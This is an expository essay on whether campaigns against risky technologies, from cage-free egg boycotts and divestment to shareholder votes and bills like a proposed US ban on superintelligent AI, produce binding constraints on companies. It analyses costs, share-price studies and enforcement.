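# Targeting companies or legislators: what campaigns against risky technologies have won

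## What counts as targeting a company, and what counts as a binding constraint?

Campaigners against a dangerous technology can press the companies that build it or the legislators and regulators who could restrict it. Opponents of advanced AI did both in the autumn of 2026. On 19 November, the day the AI developer Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated at its San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested at least four for blocking the front doors, as Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. Two months earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

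Some of the demonstrators wanted Anthropic and its competitors to rule out recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successor, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). A company could agree to that and later change its mind. The bill would not need any company's agreement, but Congress would have to pass it, and repealing it would take another act of Congress. Campaigners against pollution, tobacco and genetically modified crops faced much the same choice, and what they won is most of the evidence on how that choice tends to turn out.

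### Private and public politics

The term "private politics" comes from David Baron, a political economist at Stanford. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) applies it to conflicts that people try to resolve without relying on law or government. They are political because the parties try to further their interests by imposing their will on others. In public politics, campaigners work through a legislature, regulator or other public body to change what companies do. *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* (Hiatt, Grandy and Lee, 2015) distinguishes the two by the source of the pressure. Public politics uses the state's power to coerce, while private politics depends mostly on shaming.

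In 2000, shortly before the Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace wanted Coca-Cola to stop using hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, in its dispensing machines. According to Baron's *Going Head to Head* (2003), Greenpeace could have lobbied the Australian government or the US Congress for a ban, or asked an environmental agency for a new rule. Instead, it launched a boycott and published a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap for people to paste onto the machines. Coca-Cola announced that it would eliminate the gases by the 2004 Athens Olympics. The campaign relied entirely on private politics, and it won a company announcement rather than a binding constraint.

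*Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) describes how American campaigners concentrated on government through the 1970s, when Congress and the agencies introduced many social regulations, and turned to companies once new regulation slowed. Michael Brune, then head of the Rainforest Action Network, said his group expected to create "more democracy in the marketplace than in the government". When some companies proved too hard to target directly, campaigners went after their suppliers and distributors. More companies then began to regulate themselves in the hope of avoiding campaigns.

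### The tactics

The most familiar way to target a company is a boycott, in which customers stop buying its products. In divestment, investors sell a company's shares or bonds, or refuse to buy them, on ethical or political grounds. Investors who keep their shares can file a shareholder proposal, a written request that goes to a vote at the annual meeting. In the United States the vote is usually advisory, so management can lose it and still refuse the request. Activist groups buy stock so that they can file these proposals. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals reported holding shares in more than 80 companies in 2010, according to *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015).

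Site opposition is more local. Residents and their allies fight one plant, pipeline, laboratory or data centre, in the place where someone means to build it. Campaigners can also press a secondary target, such as a supplier, bank, insurer or big customer, whose withdrawal would hurt the company they are really after. A corporate campaign strings several of these together against one named company, with a stated demand and a threat of harm if it refuses. The political scientist Jarol Manheim, whom Woods (2019) quotes in *We Really Have to Hit Them Where it Hurts*, called such campaigns "economic, political, legal, and psychological warfare", waged in the media, the marketplace and the courts. (The courts would put part of Manheim's corporate campaign outside Baron's definition of private politics. Practitioners have not been careful about the border.)

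On the public side, campaigners lobby legislators and officials, testify at hearings, petition regulators for rules, and persuade state governments to sue. In places that allow it, they also use ballot measures to ask voters to make law directly. Disruption is less common here because the state has regular channels through which outsiders can be heard. Hiatt and colleagues cite a 30-year record of American protests in which the state was the most common target, partly for that reason. Corporations mostly lack such channels, so people with a grievance against one resort more often to pickets, blockades and boycotts.

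### Routes that mix the two

Many campaigns fit neither category. Protesters may occupy the site of a proposed plant, but if the plant needs a permit, a public official has the power to stop it. A state attorney general who sues a company uses public power, but the suit may end in a settlement that the company negotiates and signs. Public pension funds are even harder to classify, because they are arms of government that act as shareholders. *Proxies for Politics* (2026), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, lists them among the sponsors of proposals on the disclosure of corporate political spending, along with unions, faith-based investors and private asset managers.

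Even an ordinary shareholder proposal is subject to a public rule. A company that wants to keep a proposal off the ballot must first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for permission. According to McDonnell and colleagues, the commission let companies exclude proposals about assessing environmental risk until 2009, and some companies did so while others allowed them onto the ballot.

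Officials join private campaigns too. In 1995 Greenpeace organised against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the deep sea. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30 percent. The mayor of Leipzig banned Shell petrol from city vehicles, and the German economics minister announced that his ministry would join the boycott, according to Baron.

The most workable way to sort these cases is by whose decision the campaigners need. If they need a public agency to refuse a permit, the route is public, even if most of the campaigning happens at the factory gate. If a state pension fund votes its shares to change a company's policy, the route is private, because the company still makes the decision. If a legislature orders the fund to sell those shares, the case has to be described as both public and private, because lawmakers are using public politics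 to start a private tactic.

### Five questions about any limit

Knowing the route does not settle how firmly the result holds a company. Five questions do most of that work.

1. Who can enforce it? The answer might be a regulator, a court, a business partner with a contract, or nobody except the company.
2. What does a breach cost? What matters is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, which can be far below the figure printed in a statute.
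3. Which companies does it cover? If a limit holds only one, its competitors can take over the business it gives up.
4. How easily can it be undone? A chief executive can drop a policy in an afternoon. Repealing a statute takes votes.
5. Did conduct change, compared with what the company would have done anyway?

A limit is binding when someone other than the company can enforce it, a breach carries a real penalty, and the company cannot drop the limit at will. These conditions come from the questions on enforcement, cost and reversal. Whether a limit is binding is a separate matter from how much of the industry it covers and whether companies change their conduct. A binding limit may apply to only one small company, and a company may change its conduct a great deal when nothing binds it to do so.

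Suppose that a paint maker, after a boycott, promises to stop selling a toxic solvent within two years. Nobody outside the company can enforce the promise. Breaking it would somewhat damage the company's reputation, but how much depends on whether anyone is still watching, and Hiatt and colleagues note that activist pressure generally subsides once the protests end. The promise covers only one company, and its board can withdraw it at the next meeting. But the paint maker does stop selling the solvent for as long as the promise stands.

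Now suppose that a legislature bans the same solvent and fines any company that keeps selling it $5 million a year. Each seller earns $2 million a year from the solvent. A company that cares only about money will obey if it thinks the chance of being fined each year is above 40 percent, since 40 percent of $5 million is $2 million. But the agency that enforces the ban has no inspectors, so the chance of a fine is close to zero. Every company keeps selling, even though the statute covers the whole industry and would be hard to repeal.

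Passing a law does not by itself create a binding constraint. The paint maker's revocable pledge did more to protect people from the fumes than the unenforced ban did. The ban does have a lasting advantage, because a later government could hire inspectors without passing it again, while a withdrawn pledge leaves nothing to enforce. But a private campaign can also produce a limit with an outside enforcer. If the paint maker writes its pledge into a supply contract with a hardware chain, the chain can sue over a breach.

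Companies can change their conduct even when no law passes. Hiatt and colleagues followed US oil and gas companies from 1982 to 2010, when the climate movement won no federal regulation. When activists testified at congressional hearings, companies tended to adopt new internal practices that addressed the movement's concerns. When activists protested against the companies directly, the companies mostly responded outwardly, by issuing press releases and joining associations that shared the movement's aims. These are correlations in observational data, so something else may have caused both the hearings and the new practices. They are still a good reason to treat a press release as weak evidence of changed conduct.

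### Why campaigns are hard to compare

It would be convenient to count the campaigns of each kind, count the wins, and compare. Three things get in the way.

Activists choose companies they think they can beat. Baron lists what makes a good target: it sells to consumers, its customers can easily switch brands, it causes visible harm, it operates in several countries, and it has a combative style. A petrol company fits this description, but a maker of machine tools is much harder to pressure because it sells only to other businesses. Boycotts of consumer companies are therefore weak evidence of how a boycott would affect a company that sells only to businesses.

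Baron later worked out the consequences in a formal model. Companies differ in how vulnerable they are, and each must decide how far to regulate itself before it knows whether activists will target it. Many companies do just enough to make a campaign against them not worth the effort. For the most vulnerable, doing enough is expensive, so some of them risk a campaign instead. The least vulnerable ignore activists. Campaigns in the model therefore fall mainly on vulnerable companies, and a stronger threat produces fewer campaigns because more companies have already regulated themselves enough to avoid one.

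If the model is roughly right, a list of past campaigns would lead readers to overestimate a campaign's effect on a typical company, because typical companies resist pressure more than those on the list. It would also lead them to underestimate what activism achieves overall, because the list leaves out companies that changed early to avoid trouble. The list doesn't show which error is larger.

Targets also change when activists challenge them repeatedly. McDonnell and colleagues tracked 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009 and found that those facing more boycotts were more likely to set up board committees on social responsibility or publish reports on it. They also found that companies that took these steps became more receptive to later challenges, so earlier campaigns that failed may help explain why a later one wins easily.

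The second difficulty is that campaigns usually pursue both routes together. Woods notes that many activist groups try to change company behaviour, public policy and social norms at once. Companies and campaigners also take possible laws into account. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a company facing a possible regulator regulates itself to pre-empt a rule, while activists boycott to make a rule more likely. A boycott that gets nothing from the company might therefore have succeeded in the legislature, and a company might make a generous concession to avoid a law. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, studied shareholder actions and regulatory threats together for similar reasons, but Hiatt and colleagues could still write in 2015 that few studies had considered both.

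People generally remember the boycotts that worked, Baron observes, and a full count would probably show that most fail. Few people now recall that in 1982 Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a national boycott unless it placed 15 percent of its bank deposits, purchases and wholesale distributorships with black-owned businesses. The company publicised its existing minority programmes, its chairman refused to meet Jackson for months, and Jackson never got the agreement he wanted. Evidence from share prices is also mixed. One study that Baron cites found that the announcement of 40 boycotts between 1969 and 1991 lowered the targets' share prices, while another found that 54 targeted companies gained value.

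Systematic data on campaigns against companies came late. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) describes its dataset of US environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003 as one of the first of its kind. Legislative campaigns are also hard to assess, because people remember the acts that passed and forget the bills that died in committee. Comparisons deserve the most weight when campaigns against the same technology took different routes in different places, or when someone counted the failures.

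### Constraint is not merit

What follows considers only whether a campaign constrained a company, not whether the constraint was a good idea. The Brent Spar campaign won outright by this measure, because Shell dropped its plan to sink the buoy, but the benefit to the environment was doubtful. Baron relates that an article in the journal *Nature* soon concluded that the environmental effect of sinking it would probably have been minimal, and that some scientists thought disposal on land carried the greater risk. Greenpeace had estimated that 5,000 tons of oil sludge were left on board, against Shell's estimate of about 100. Greenpeace later admitted that its figure was wrong and apologised, but Shell kept to its decision, and the Brent Spar ended up as part of a quay in Norway.

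## When does a company give in to a campaign?

A company that faces a campaign can grant the demand, or refuse and take the consequences. Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, model this choice as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An activist group makes a demand, for example that a restaurant chain buy only eggs from hens kept outside cages. The group promises a reward if the chain agrees, perhaps public praise, and threatens harm if it refuses, perhaps a boycott. The chain agrees if

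profit under the demand + reward ≥ present profit − harm.

For the chain to give in, the reward and the harm together must be at least as large as the profit it would lose by changing its eggs.

The group does not know what sort of company it faces. The company has probability *p* of being responsive, meaning that it makes this comparison. Otherwise it is recalcitrant and refuses any offer. The group provides the reward only if the company agrees, and carries out the boycott only if it refuses. Threatening a company that will almost certainly agree therefore uses few of the group's resources, because the group will rarely have to carry out the threat. Companies that are more likely to be responsive face bigger threats and bigger demands.

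In a version of Baron and Diermeier's model with explicit cost functions, the group's best threat is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the size of its best reward if praise and boycotts cost the same to deliver. At *p* = 0.5 the two are equal, and at *p* = 0.8 the threat is four times as large. If each unit of improvement costs the company twice as much, the group does best to apply half as much pressure, and each unit of pressure produces half as much change, so the group asks for a quarter as much improvement.

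*Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014) reports that most real campaigns offer no reward and that the harm they threaten is usually to the company's reputation. One possible reason, based on the 2007 model, is that rewards on their own make the objectionable business more profitable and can draw new investment into it, while harm discourages investment.

### Concession cost and campaign cost

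A former campaigner at the Humane League, an animal protection group, arrived at nearly the same rule from experience. A company estimates what it would lose by granting the demand (the concession cost) and what it would lose by refusing and enduring the campaign (the campaign cost). It gives in when the campaign cost is at least as large. The campaigner had no statistics to support this rule and called it an oversimplification, but thought something like it explained most of the difference between companies that gave in and companies that held out.

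Here is an example with invented numbers. A restaurant chain spends $20 million a year on eggs, and cage-free eggs would cost it 15 percent more, so its concession cost is $3 million a year. The chain expects a campaign to reduce its $1 billion in annual sales by 2 percent, or $20 million. It makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, so its campaign cost is $4 million a year for as long as the campaign lasts. The chain gives in because conceding costs $1 million a year less than enduring the campaign.

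If the price premium were 25 percent and everything else stayed the same, the concession would cost $5 million a year and the chain would refuse. The chain would switch from agreeing to refusing at a premium just above 20 percent.

Eggs suit this kind of campaign because the concession cost is small and has a ceiling. They are one ingredient among many, and a buyer can look up the price. (The campaigner doubted that the same held for AI developers, since nobody can say what falling behind a competitor would cost.)

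A pledge with a distant deadline lets the chain avoid the campaign now and pay nothing extra for eggs until the deadline. The chain then has to weigh the extra cost of the eggs against the harm from a campaign again, and by that time the campaigners may be busy elsewhere.

### Cage-free eggs

Cage-free campaigns are the best-documented success of this method. Companies made most of their pledges from 2015 onwards. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 animal protection groups, counted nearly 2,600 pledges worldwide and 1,199 companies that had completed the switch, according to The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024).

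For several years companies kept most of their pledges. Lewis Bollard, of the funder Open Philanthropy, found that they had fulfilled 88 percent of the pledges then due. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* gives the alliance's figure as 89 percent in 2024 and 92 percent a year later.

More than 1,000 pledges, about 40 percent of the total, had a 2025 deadline. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, found that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2025, compared with 93 percent of those due by 2024. The 64 percent includes the older pledges, so the rate for pledges with a 2025 deadline must be a good deal lower. These figures count pledges rather than hens, so a pledge from a small café chain counts as much as one from a multinational.

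Some companies have openly changed the terms of their cage-free pledges. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, lists ten multinationals that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 and had not confirmed doing so in Asia. Unilever, which last reported being 100 percent cage-free in Europe and North America but only 7 percent in Asia and Oceania, said it would end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz now commits only to North America and Europe. Sodexo gave itself until as late as 2035 in some countries. In the United States, the grocery chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Open Philanthropy had reported years earlier that Marriott and Burger King had postponed pledges and that Disney and Hilton had only partly fulfilled theirs.

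Companies that fall behind on their cage-free pledges usually blame supply or price. They are partly right. One researcher estimated that 75 percent of American hens would have to be cage-free by 2025 to satisfy the pledges, and the actual share is about 46 percent, up from 6 percent in 2015. But egg producers generally convert their barns when buyers require it, so buyers that delay help create the shortage. Faunalytics cites a survey of 37 US producers, none of whom expected a lasting shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026.

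Campaigners monitor compliance themselves by reading company reports, asking suppliers what a company buys, and sometimes relying on third-party audits. If a company falls short, they can name it publicly or start another campaign. Abito and colleagues argue that an agreement without legal force holds only while activists can credibly threaten to campaign again. Most cage-free pledges therefore do not count as binding constraints, even though many changed what companies bought.

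Pressure on companies can produce legally binding commitments. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,000 garment workers, more than 70 companies, most of them European retail brands, signed a binding agreement on safety in their suppliers' factories. American retailers faced much the same public outrage, but most stayed out and formed their own alliance, whose commitments had no legal force.

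Legislatures have also written part of the cage-free demand into law. Ten US states have banned battery cages, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both, and these laws apply regardless of what a company has promised. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012 but still allows larger "enriched" ones. In November 2026, Humane World for Animals was still urging the European Commission to bring forward a stronger law (*EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering*).

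The laws make it harder to tell how much the campaigns achieved, because some companies would have had to switch anyway. The best evidence Faunalytics cites is a study of 44 countries over 13 years. It found that, after controlling for legislation, each additional pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free, or 3.5 points per 100 pledges.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, noted in 2018 that many large companies announced pledges right after campaigners targeted them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners. It also noted that new pledges dried up when the campaigning paused. This suggests that the campaigns caused the pledges, but nobody has the full list of targets, tactics and dates needed to test this properly.

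### What protests and boycotts do to share prices

What a campaign costs a company is hard to observe directly, but share prices give a rough idea of what investors expect the cost to be. In 2007 the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of 342 protests against listed American companies, all reported by the *New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. They used the preceding 239 days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market. They compared actual returns with that estimate over 26 days, starting 20 days before the protest because news of a protest often leaks.

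On average, the shares did about 1 percent worse than expected. When King and Soule excluded cases with other major company news in the same period, the gap shrank to 0.4 percent, so that news probably accounts for some of the larger figure.

The subject of the protest mattered more than its size. Other things being equal, returns were about 4 percentage points lower when protesters raised labour issues and about 5.5 points lower when they raised consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *Times* was associated with a further loss of a tenth of a percent. Neither the number of protesters nor an accompanying boycott made a detectable difference.

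In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) studied which companies concede, using American boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a great deal of media attention, and the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had already been declining.

A follow-up, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), measures share prices over two-day windows for 133 boycotts from the same years. Kellogg School of Management's summary, *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), reports that prices fell by an average of 0.5 percent after the announcement, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession.

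Half a percent of a $10 billion company's value is $50 million, far more than the egg bill in the example above. But the company doesn't lose that amount in cash when its share price falls, and investors may change their minds within weeks. The success rate is probably too high too, because King's data leave out boycotts that no national newspaper reported.

Boycotts can hurt a company without reducing its sales. In January 1991, as the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel faced protests for dismissing gay and lesbian employees, its shares did 26 percent worse than expected, although there was no evidence of lower sales. The 1960 sit-ins against segregation in Greensboro, North Carolina, put more direct financial pressure on stores. A Woolworth's manager reported that the protests had cost the store about $200,000 and halved its profits. Woolworth's and other local stores eventually agreed to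 integrate.

King has since wondered whether boycotts are becoming less effective. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, he suggested that with so many boycotts competing for attention, a company might do better to wait until the media turn to something else.

### Brands, substitutes and secondary targets

If campaigns do most of their damage to reputation, famous companies have more to lose. King compared boycotted companies by their place in *Fortune*'s ranking of most admired firms. Those near the top drew 4.4 times as much media coverage as unranked ones. Their reputation protected their share price at first, but the coverage then eroded that protection.

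Substitutes raise the campaign cost when customers can switch brands, and they lower the concession cost when the company can easily replace the disputed ingredient or process. Cage-free campaigns had both advantages in Europe and North America, where diners could eat somewhere else and restaurants could order different eggs. In much of Asia the second advantage is weaker. Producers in China and Southeast Asia report scarce land and high operating costs, which may help explain why multinationals have kept their promises in the West but not there.

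Most shoppers could not name an egg producer, so protests outside a hen barn would cost the producer very little, while converting the barn would cost it a lot. Campaigners therefore press a secondary target, the restaurant or supermarket that buys the eggs. A campaign can cost that company a lot because it depends on its brand, while conceding only means paying somewhat more for one ingredient. Once it agrees, it requires its suppliers to meet the demand, and the producer has to weigh the cost of new barns against the loss of a large customer.

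Pressuring a secondary target works when it cares much less about the disputed practice than the main target does, and when the main target cannot easily replace it. Big buyers are often hard to replace. Walmart has more than 10,000 suppliers in China, according to Abito and colleagues. They also cite a study of 74 large firms, more than half of which imposed environmental requirements on suppliers that went beyond the law. European supermarkets were in a similar position in the conflict over genetically modified food.

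The secondary target can be a business partner rather than a customer. In 1996 the Rainbow Coalition and the National Organization for Women boycotted Mitsubishi for tolerating sexual harassment, and Chrysler for its alliance with Mitsubishi. Pickets appeared outside Chrysler's headquarters and at local dealerships. Campaigners can also apply pressure through a chain of intermediaries. One plan quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003) was to get drivers to press petrol stations, the stations to press oil companies, and the oil companies to press governments.

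### What the comparison leaves out

The cost rule treats a company as a single decision-maker and counts employees only when they affect its finances, for instance if a damaged reputation makes recruitment harder. But staff may care about the demand for its own sake, and they can argue for it in internal meetings. If they persuade the company, an observer might credit a protest that had little to do with the decision.

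Managers' convictions can push the decision either way. A chief executive who thinks caging hens is wrong may concede even when refusing would be cheaper, while one who thinks it wrong to yield to pressure may fight at a loss. Baron and Diermeier represent these differences as a probability that a company is recalcitrant. This keeps the mathematics simple but doesn't help campaigners recognise a recalcitrant company in advance.

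The simple rule also covers only one demand at a time, while companies worry about the next one. King advises highly admired companies to concede early, before the coverage builds up. The longer version of Baron and Diermeier's model shows why this is risky. Once a company has improved its practices, activists can treat the improvement as the new starting point and ask for more. A company that gives in easily also reveals that it is responsive, which invites harsher campaigns. It may therefore refuse a demand it could easily meet, to look tough. Activists can reduce this fear if they have a reputation for leaving companies alone after a deal.

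Food companies had some reason to worry. In 2016, a year after the wave of cage-free pledges began, advocates introduced the Better Chicken Commitment, which asks companies to buy meat from slower-growing birds that are given more space and slaughtered more humanely. Meeting it adds 6 to 22 percent to the cost of producing a chicken, which is a fried-chicken chain's main ingredient. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled 6 percent of the commitments due by the end of 2025, and 76 percent of the companies with such a deadline had published nothing about their progress.

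## Have divestment and shareholder votes constrained companies?

Customers can only threaten a company's sales and reputation. Investors can also sell its shares, which might make it harder for the company to raise money, or keep the shares and vote against the people who run it.

Divestment could constrain a company financially or politically. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, and the company must offer a higher return to anyone who puts in new money. That return is its cost of capital, and a higher one makes some projects unprofitable. Even if the sales do little financial harm, they might mark the industry as disreputable, which could make it easier for legislators to restrict it. Divestment would then constrain the company only if legislators acted.

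### Why selling shares barely raises the cost of capital

When an investor sells shares on a stock exchange, another investor buys them, and no money leaves the company. Berk and van Binsbergen point out in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025) that the buyer probably cares less about the company's conduct than the seller did, so shareholder pressure on the company weakens. Any financial effect has to come from the lower price needed to attract the buyer.

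Suppose 100 investors each have a dollar in the stock market, and polluting companies make up 27 percent of the market. Each investor holds 27 cents' worth of polluters. Two investors then sell theirs and buy shares in clean companies instead. The other 98 now have to own all $27 worth of polluters, or about 27.55 cents each. They will want a slightly higher return for holding the extra half cent, because their portfolios have become less balanced. But clean and polluting shares mostly rise and fall together, so the 98 investors need compensation only for the extra risk specific to polluters.

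The general formula follows the same steps. Let polluters make up a share *V* of the market, and let investors with a fraction *γ* of the wealth refuse to own them. Each remaining investor's holding of polluters grows from *V* to *V*/(1 − *γ*), an increase of *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*). If *ρ* is the correlation between the returns on clean and polluting shares, the fraction of the polluters' risk that is peculiar to them is 1 − *ρ*². Finally, let *M* be the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. Then

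rise in the cost of capital ≈ *M* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²).

Berk and van Binsbergen use a risk premium of 6 percent, a polluting share of 27 percent, a correlation of 0.93 and a divesting fraction of 2 percent, roughly the share of mutual fund money in socially conscious funds. Multiplying 6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) gives a little over 0.004 percent, which they report as 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A company that raised $10 billion for new projects would have to earn about $440,000 a year more on them, which would hardly change its plans.

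The effect of divestment depends heavily on how many investors take part. If ethical investors hold 33 percent of the money, the industry's own highest estimate of its share, the cost of capital rises by about a tenth of a percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that a substantial effect would need more than 80 percent. They also found that when a company joined the index tracked by the largest social index fund, its share price rose by an average of 0.24 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

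The formula assumes that buyers care only about risk and return and can easily trade one share for another. Other economists have estimated larger effects on polluters' cost of capital, and the size is still in dispute. Even if the cost rose a lot, a polluter might respond by putting off investments in cleaner equipment. A company that pays for new projects out of profits may not need outside investors.

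### South Africa

The best-known divestment campaign targeted companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined whether the boycott of South Africa affected share prices. Their work included an event study, the method King and Soule applied to protests. It covered ten political events between March 1985 and October 1986, according to TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived* (2008). They found that pressure from legislators and shareholders had little discernible effect on the value of the banks and corporations involved, or on South African financial markets, and the same was true of the companies'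 own withdrawals. One explanation from the economists, quoted by NextBillion, is that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to "more indifferent investors and countries".

The Daily Bruin (2014) reported that Welch later told students that even the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, the American sanctions law, had produced no statistically significant change on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. This doesn't mean the campaign failed politically. It is also weak evidence about companies that depend on the business under attack, because most of the American companies did so little trade in South Africa that they had little to lose.

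Bank loans may be a better target than shares, because there are fewer potential lenders than potential shareholders. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) cites an estimate that American bank lending to South Africa fell from $4.7 billion in 1984 to $3.2 billion by the end of 1985. South Africa couldn't easily replace the loans. Debt due within a year grew from 56 percent of the total in 1982 to 82 percent in 1986, and the government brought in exchange controls. But Teoh and her co-authors put the American loans far lower, at about $1.3 billion for the banks in their sample. Several other countries had debt crises in the 1980s, so it is unclear how much of South Africa's trouble came from the campaign.

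Share prices did react when a legislature nearly banned the business outright. In May 1974 the Swedish parliament, split 175 to 175, tied in a vote on whether to forbid Swedish companies to operate in South Africa and several colonial territories. Parliament drew lots to break the tie, and the ban failed. Siming (2026) finds that the exposed companies' shares then rose sharply. Because chance decided the outcome, the rise is unusually clean evidence that investors thought the ban would have been expensive for those companies.

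### Does stigma lead to law?

By 2013 campaigners were urging universities and pension funds to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. Ansar and colleagues doubted that this would hurt the companies financially. University endowments and public funds managed about $12 trillion, with perhaps 2 to 5 percent of it in oil and gas shares, so even complete divestment would move only $240 billion to $600 billion. Past campaigns had moved only a small part of the money they could have. Coal companies were more exposed because they were much smaller and their shares were harder to sell.

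Ansar and colleagues expected stigma to matter more. They reported that campaigners had successfully lobbied for restrictive laws in "almost every" earlier campaign they reviewed. (Caldecott omitted the "almost" in a comment quoted in Mongabay's *divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013).) If investors came to expect a carbon tax, they would lower their estimates of the companies' future profits, even if they had no moral objection to fossil fuels.

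The evidence that divestment campaigns lead to laws is thin. The report, which WWF-UK helped to fund, is a qualitative review, and its table of outcomes has no entry for the campaigns against biotechnology and nuclear power. Where a law did follow a campaign, the review doesn't establish that divestment helped to cause it. For tobacco, the influence ran partly the other way, because pension funds began selling in the mid-1990s partly in response to a push for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. The laws also didn't always affect the conduct that campaigners cared about. Congress passed the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act in 2007, but Asian state oil companies kept Sudan's oil flowing.

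Later work on fossil fuels has looked more at public debate than at statutes. *Impacts of the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement* (2018) concludes that the movement had small direct effects but significantly changed how people talked about the industry. That change may help bills pass, but the United States still has no federal carbon tax. Nobody has shown how much, if at all, divestment makes restrictive laws more likely.

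### What a shareholder vote can compel

Most American shareholders vote by proxy instead of attending the annual meeting, so a shareholder proposal has little chance unless it appears in the materials the company sends out. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out when a company must include a proposal.

The rule can force a vote, but the vote is usually advisory. Lawyers call such proposals precatory, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) contrasts them with proposals to amend a company's bylaws, which would change its internal rules. A board that ignores a precatory vote still risks annoying the shareholders who will vote on its members' seats the following year.

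A large vote can still persuade management. In 2017 Exxon fought a proposal that it report how climate change could hurt its business. The proposal was not binding, but it won 63 percent of the vote, and Exxon agreed to publish the information.

Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder activism and firms' voluntary disclosure of climate change risks*, tested whether this happens more generally. Each year CDP, a London non-profit, asks large companies about three kinds of climate risk: regulatory, physical and other. The researchers counted how many of these kinds 265 large American companies described between 2010 and 2016. The average was 2.2 per company. After an environmental proposal, the count rose by about 0.10, or 4.6 to 4.7 percent, which is roughly one more kind of risk described for every ten proposals.

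Because shareholders might have targeted companies that were about to disclose anyway, Flammer and colleagues looked at waves in which one investor sent the same proposal to at least five companies in a season. Such an investor probably did not choose each company for its willingness to disclose. The estimated effect grew to 0.35, though with a wider margin of error. Most of the proposals had lost their votes, which suggests that filing one was enough to get management's attention.

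Disclosure also cost the companies little. Shares of companies that disclosed after activism did about 1 percent better than expected over the 21 days around the publication of their answers. If investors reward disclosure, a company may gain overall by disclosing and has little reason to refuse.

An oil company can disclose every climate risk it faces and still pump more oil that year. CDP answers record what companies tell their investors, so a rise in them isn't evidence of lower emissions. Even for disclosure, Flammer thinks a legal requirement would probably work better than shareholder activism. The SEC adopted such a requirement in 2024 but paused it within weeks because of lawsuits. It never took effect, and in May 2026 the commission formally proposed rescinding it, according to Ballotpedia's *SEC formally proposes rescinding Biden-era climate disclosure rule* (2026).

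### Three new directors at Exxon

The one shareholder vote that binds a company is the election of its directors. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02 percent of Exxon, nominated four candidates for the company's 12-member board. It argued that Exxon had spent heavily for poor returns and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. The three giant fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, each backed at least some of the candidates, and three of the four won seats. No earlier climate campaign by shareholders had achieved a comparable result at an American oil company.

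In January 2022 Exxon announced an ambition to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. This excluded the much larger emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. In 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a big shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon's production rose from about 3.7 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2021 to 4.3 million in 2024, partly because of that purchase.

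The old board might have expanded even faster, and high energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine gave every producer a reason to pump more. But the new directors did not make Exxon a smaller oil company, and many of the shareholders who elected them had wanted better returns, not a smaller company. Engine No. 1 itself joined Chevron in 2025 in a plan to build gas-fired power plants for data centres.

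### The route narrows

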